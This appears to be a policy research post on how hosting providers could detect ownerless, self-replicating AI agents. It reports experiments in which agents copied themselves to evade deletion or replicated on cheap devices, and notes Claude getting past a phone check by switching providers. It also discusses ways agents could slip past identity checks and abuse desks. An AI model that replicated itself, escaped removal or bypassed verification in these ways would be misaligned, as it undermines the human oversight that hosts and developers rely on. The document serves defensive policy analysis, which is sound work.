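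A later experiment by the same laboratory is closer to abuse handling. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an automated process kept deleting the copies of an agent that had instructions to keep its service available. The agent could solve this by setting up a separate deployment that the process didn't touch. Of 21 models and variants, 18 started new copies at least once, but only seven ever moved to a separate deployment. Many of the others kept adding copies where the process was deleting them, which is comparable to renting again from a host that has just closed the account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, moving to a separate deployment in seven of ten trials. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

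### Copies that no host can remove

Self-copying agents might not need hosting companies. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of small models on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps for copying themselves, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

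Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think such an agent would spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. If doubling took three days, removals would outpace copying only if the average copy lasted less than 4.3 days (3/ln 2). A TV box has no hosting account to suspend, so its owner or the owner's internet provider would have to deal with the agent.

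### Which tests used real hosts?

| Test | Where the copies ran | Who obtained the machines | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Controlled test environments | The agent, in simplified tasks | Simplified |
| Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | A test cluster | The researchers | None |
| Air and colleagues, main experiment | Isolated environments on one server | The researchers | None |
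| Air and colleagues, chain | Servers from three real hosts | The researchers rented them, and the agent broke in | None for the agent |

None of these tests required an agent to open an account with a real host, pass its identity check and copy itself there while the host tried to remove it. In Palisade's chain, the real hosts had ordinary human customers, and the only servers attacked were ones the researchers had rented, so nobody had a reason to complain. Bewick's agent rented from a real host, but nobody was trying to remove it. The phone check that delayed Claude's upload to PyPI was real, but it was for an email account rather than a server.

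## What would make hosts notice ownerless agents?

An agent that rents its own servers has to open accounts, and the most common proposal is to check who is opening them. Once an account is open, hosts could ask the customer to confirm that a person is still responsible for it, agents could carry identifiers, and AI developers or members of the public could send hosts a specific kind of warning. Each measure would find only some ownerless agents.

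| Measure | Escaped agent | Abandoned agent | Released agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up | Yes, unless it has convincing papers or uses someone else's account | No, because its owner passed the check | Only if it opens its own account |
| Repeated confirmation by a person | Yes, with the same exceptions | Yes, at the next check | Not while its creator or a paid stand-in confirms |
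| Contract clause requiring a named human | Helps removal, not detection | Helps removal, not detection | Helps removal, not detection |
| Identifier for each agent | Only where services demand one | Only if identifiers expire | Only where services demand one |
| Warning from an AI developer | If it uses the developer's service | If it uses the developer's service | If it uses the developer's service |
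| Shared report category | If somebody reports it | If somebody reports it | If somebody reports it |

### Identity checks at sign-up

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to check their customers as banks do. Providers would collect each customer company's name, proof of incorporation and list of directors, and the name, birth date, address and government ID number of everyone who owns or controls it. They would then check these details against official registers.

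A footnote in the proposal describes a runaway AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power, perhaps to copy itself. It says providers should make sure that customers are "legitimate legal entities". That check would stop an escaped agent with a made-up name, but it might not stop a company with no human members, which is a legal entity if Shawn Bayern's reading of American law is right. Such a company would have more trouble naming the people who control it than showing that it is a legal entity.

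However, the checks would apply only to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. At the H100 rental prices in Palisade's self-copying study, an agent with 16 of these processors would need 90 to 140 years to spend that much. A threshold also encourages customers to split their orders. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their deposits to stay below the limit. An agent with copies at several hosts would already have its orders split, even if it wasn't trying to avoid a check.

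*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is much broader. It would cover any rented server, however small, on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. Providers would record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account. They would have to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer or had substantial control over it. They would also need procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close an account if they couldn't verify these identities.

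The draft exempts a customer from these checks if the customer and all its owners are American. An American company with no members has no owners, so on a literal reading it would qualify. A regulator would probably reject that reading, but an automated sign-up system might still exempt the company.

The draft rule seems never to have become law. A March 2025 copy of its entry in the AI policy database AGORA, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as unfinished. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, describes the final rule as still to come.

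A narrower American rule did take effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to give companies from China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

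The limit is 12 million on the Commerce Department's scale of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, and an agent with 16 would use about 2 per cent of it. The agent also has no headquarters, in China or anywhere else. The rule may not survive in full, because Congress hasn't passed a bill that would clearly authorise it, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

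India has a rule closer to the 2024 draft. Since 2022, its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers to record customers' validated names and addresses, the purpose of the rental and who owns the customer, and to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. China requires customers to register under their real names before they rent cloud servers on the mainland. The EU has no general equivalent for hosts, though its NIS2 directive requires companies that register domain names to verify customers' details.

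### The burden on small hosts and on privacy

The Commerce Department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. Its estimates of the total annual cost ranged from about $270,000 to $171.7 million, partly because it didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837.

A customer who rents a server for $5 a month brings in $60 a year, so the check would cost about two-thirds of the first year's revenue from that customer. The department also expected each provider to spend between $6,600 and $43,200 a year on updating its procedures and certifying them. That is between 11 and 72 per cent of revenue for a host with 1,000 such customers, but a very small share for a large cloud provider.

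The draft offered small hosts some relief. A reseller could adopt the procedures of the larger company it rents from, and the department could exempt providers with good security practices. Software can check a passport in much less than 20 minutes, though cheap automated checks may be easier to fool with a forgery. Some companies would probably do little until somebody enforced the rule. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

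Privacy advocates object that checks on a few suspects require data on everyone. CDT, an American civil liberties group, points out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that a host can exempt Americans only if they first prove that they are American. CDT also argues that storing customers' details for a long time conflicts with good practice and perhaps with European privacy law. A leak of those records could endanger a dissident who runs a website or a whistleblower service. Anonymous speech also has legal protection in the United States.

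Hosts could answer part of this objection by storing less. An outside company could check the customer's documents, tell the host only that a real person had passed, and reveal the name if a court ordered it. Hosts could also exempt shared web hosting from the check, since it suits anonymous publishers better than agents. But some people who need anonymity also rent virtual servers, for instance to run Tor relays, and exempting them would also exempt an agent using the same cheap product.

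### What domain names show

The closest evidence on whether such checks reduce abuse comes from companies that sell domain names. ICANN (2025), the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, funded a comparison of more than 29,000 domains, half of them malicious, across 73 features of the services that sold them. Low prices, automated purchasing and a lack of identity verification were all associated with more abuse.

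In the study, "verification" meant that a seller checked an email address or phone number before the purchase, according to the researchers' slides from RIPE 90, a meeting of network operators. The study therefore provides little evidence about passport checks or live video calls, which should be harder for an agent to pass. In the PyPI incident, a phone check delayed Claude only until it found a provider without one.

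The comparison also can't show whether a strict seller prevents abuse or sends it to a laxer competitor, since either would leave the strict seller with fewer malicious names. Still, the result should worry hosts that are making it easier for software to open accounts, because they are adding one of the features that were associated with abuse.

A duty to act on complaints has improved the handling of reports more clearly than it has reduced abuse. Since April 2024, ICANN has required domain sellers and registries to act against phishing, malware and similar abuse. A year later, reports were being handled better, but SIDN, which runs .nl, left open in *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* whether abuse had fallen. Rose and Aaron (2026) estimate that bad actors registered up to 16.8 million domains in 2025, a fifth of all new ones.

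That figure is disputed. In an ICANN mailing-list thread, *New Interisle Study* (2026), a participant objected that calling a domain malicious because it is on a blocklist relies on "third party rumor". The objection would apply more strongly to a list of suspected ownerless agents, since outsiders can rarely prove that an agent has no owner.

### Asking again whether anyone is there

A host would have to verify customers again after sign-up to find agents whose owners have since died or lost interest. The 2024 draft would have required "periodic continued verification" of customers' details, but didn't specify how often.

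The host would need an answer from a person, because an agent can click a link in an email or write a convincing reply. It might ask the named customer to join a short video call or repeat the original identity check. Current AI can imitate faces and voices, so even a video call is weaker evidence than it once was.

If owners disappear at random times, a yearly check would come an average of six months after an owner disappears, and a 30-day deadline would extend the delay to seven months. Quarterly checks would cut the total to about two and a half months. But at $39 each, four checks a year would cost $156, more than twice the yearly revenue from the $5 server. A host could save money by checking only customers whose sign-in records suggest they are absent.

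Many of the people who missed the deadline would be ordinary customers. Suppose a host has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to ownerless agents, and 1 per cent of the other customers fail to reply in time. The host would then flag about 10,000 legitimate accounts to find at most 100 agents. Those legitimate accounts might include one for a weather station that has run untouched for years, or one for a charity whose volunteer has changed email address.

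The host could reduce the harm to absent-minded customers by tightening restrictions slowly. It could first stop the account from ordering new servers, then limit its outgoing connections, and wait several months before deleting anything. The first step would not affect most small customers, but it would stop an agent from spreading to more servers at that host. However, each step also warns the agent to move elsewhere, and going slowly gives it more time to do so.

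A contract clause would give the host clear grounds to act when nobody replies. It might require every account running an AI agent to name a person who can stop the agent and who must respond to a request within a week. Existing terms mostly assume that a responsible customer exists, and don't require someone who can switch the software off. If the clause required a human instead of a legal entity, a company with no human members couldn't satisfy it.

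Such a clause is easy to write. Businesses might object that employees leave, but naming a deputy would solve that. Companies that sell directly to agents, such as Conway, would probably object more strongly. A released agent could also pay someone to lend their name. If the clause made that person liable for damage, the agent would have to pay them more, and at least one person would be responsible for the agent.

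### Identifiers for AI agents

Identifiers would let a host recognise the agent itself rather than the customer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and letting those who deal with the system look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how an identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, and the companies that developed and deployed it.

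If an agent sends an unwanted email that carries an identifier, the recipient can look it up and find out whom to contact. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how the look-up could work between companies. Each agent would have a global identifier that points to a local one in its home company's systems, and the home company could confirm that the agent exists. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let an administrator restrict one program without affecting the rest.

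*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype for scientific publishing that comes closest to what a host would need. The prototype gives AI systems that contribute to research a permanent number and a public record of the base model, its version and a linked human operator. A journal could request the number when it receives a manuscript. A host could request it at sign-up and then write to the operator.

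Technical standards mostly deal with the simpler question of how to identify the program that sent a request. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, began work on Web Bot Auth, a method for programs to sign their web requests with a cryptographic key. A website can then verify which key signed a request, but this doesn't show that a person is responsible for the program unless someone has checked who holds the key.

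An ownerless agent has little reason to carry an accurate identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent could drop its identifier or steal another. Hosts couldn't treat a missing identifier as suspicious, because ordinary programs don't have one and extending the system to all software may be infeasible. Identifiers would work better if model services and payment companies refused agents without them, and if each identifier expired unless its operator renewed it. An abandoned agent would then lose access automatically, but so would a lawful agent whose operator forgot to renew.

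### Warnings from AI developers

An AI developer that suspected one of its users was an ownerless agent could send the host the server's IP address, the times of the agent's requests and a short explanation. The host would match the address and times to an account and ask the customer to say who is responsible for the agent. This would take little work, because the developer already has the data and the host would need to check only a few accounts.

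No developer is known to routinely warn hosts about agents. In the closest precedents, from 2026, OpenAI and AISI were dealing with problems caused by their own agents. A developer would have less incentive to investigate a stranger's agent that pays its bills. If the developer only stopped serving the agent, it might continue running on the same server with another developer's model. Warning the host could prevent that.

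Customers might reasonably object to a model service reporting them to their hosting company. Software that a company leaves running overnight may look as if it has no owner, and its messages may contain trade secrets. American law restricts what communications and computing services may disclose. It protects the content of messages more strictly than records such as IP addresses, at least when the recipient isn't a government. It isn't settled how far these rules apply to AI developers. A warning that left out the agent's messages would be legally safer but would give the host less evidence.

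### A report category, and how people could misuse it

Members of the public have no standard way to report a runaway agent. Hosts and security organisations could agree on a category for these reports, as they have for phishing and spam. A report might have to include the server's address, the time, evidence that an AI agent is running there, any harm it has done, and any attempts to reach an owner. The host's software could then send these reports to someone trained to handle them, and hosts would be able to count them for the first time.

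Adding a new category would take little work, but hosts might be slow to adopt it, since few had adopted the X-ARF reporting format by 2018. It also wouldn't make the central claim easier to prove.

A business could falsely report a competitor's automated customer service as ownerless. This is plausible, since three of the 19 hosts that received false complaints from Canali and colleagues acted against a clean site. The best protection would be for hosts to respond to a report only by questioning the named person, through a phone number they had already verified. A real owner could answer in minutes and end the complaint. Hosts could also stop accepting reports from people who repeatedly made false ones. But many reports filed under different names could still keep a small company answering questions for days.

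### Hosts outside the rules

Checks by some hosts may push agents to other hosts. When the Commerce Department first asked for comments on its plans, companies warned that restrictions could drive foreign customers to providers abroad. Similarly, in 2022 ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark, which sell private internet connections, removed their servers from India over the country's requirement to keep customer records.

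Identity checks could still slow an agent's spread. In the earlier copying model, a quiet copy made about 11.6 others before a slow abuse desk removed it. If identity checks blocked nine out of ten attempts, it would make about 1.2. If they blocked 19 out of 20, it would make only 0.6, too few to replace itself. Speeding up the abuse desk had a much smaller effect. But these estimates assume that each failed attempt takes the agent two days. An agent that could try another host within minutes would soon find one that didn't check.

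Governments can influence some foreign hosts through their suppliers. The November 2026 export rule does this for advanced chips, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect suppliers to ask about their customers' customers, which could also reveal who rents from resellers. A host that offers only cheap virtual servers doesn't need those chips. The networks that connect it to the internet could put pressure on it, as they have on hosts that shelter criminals. But they would have little reason to disconnect a host just because it doesn't ask its customers' names.
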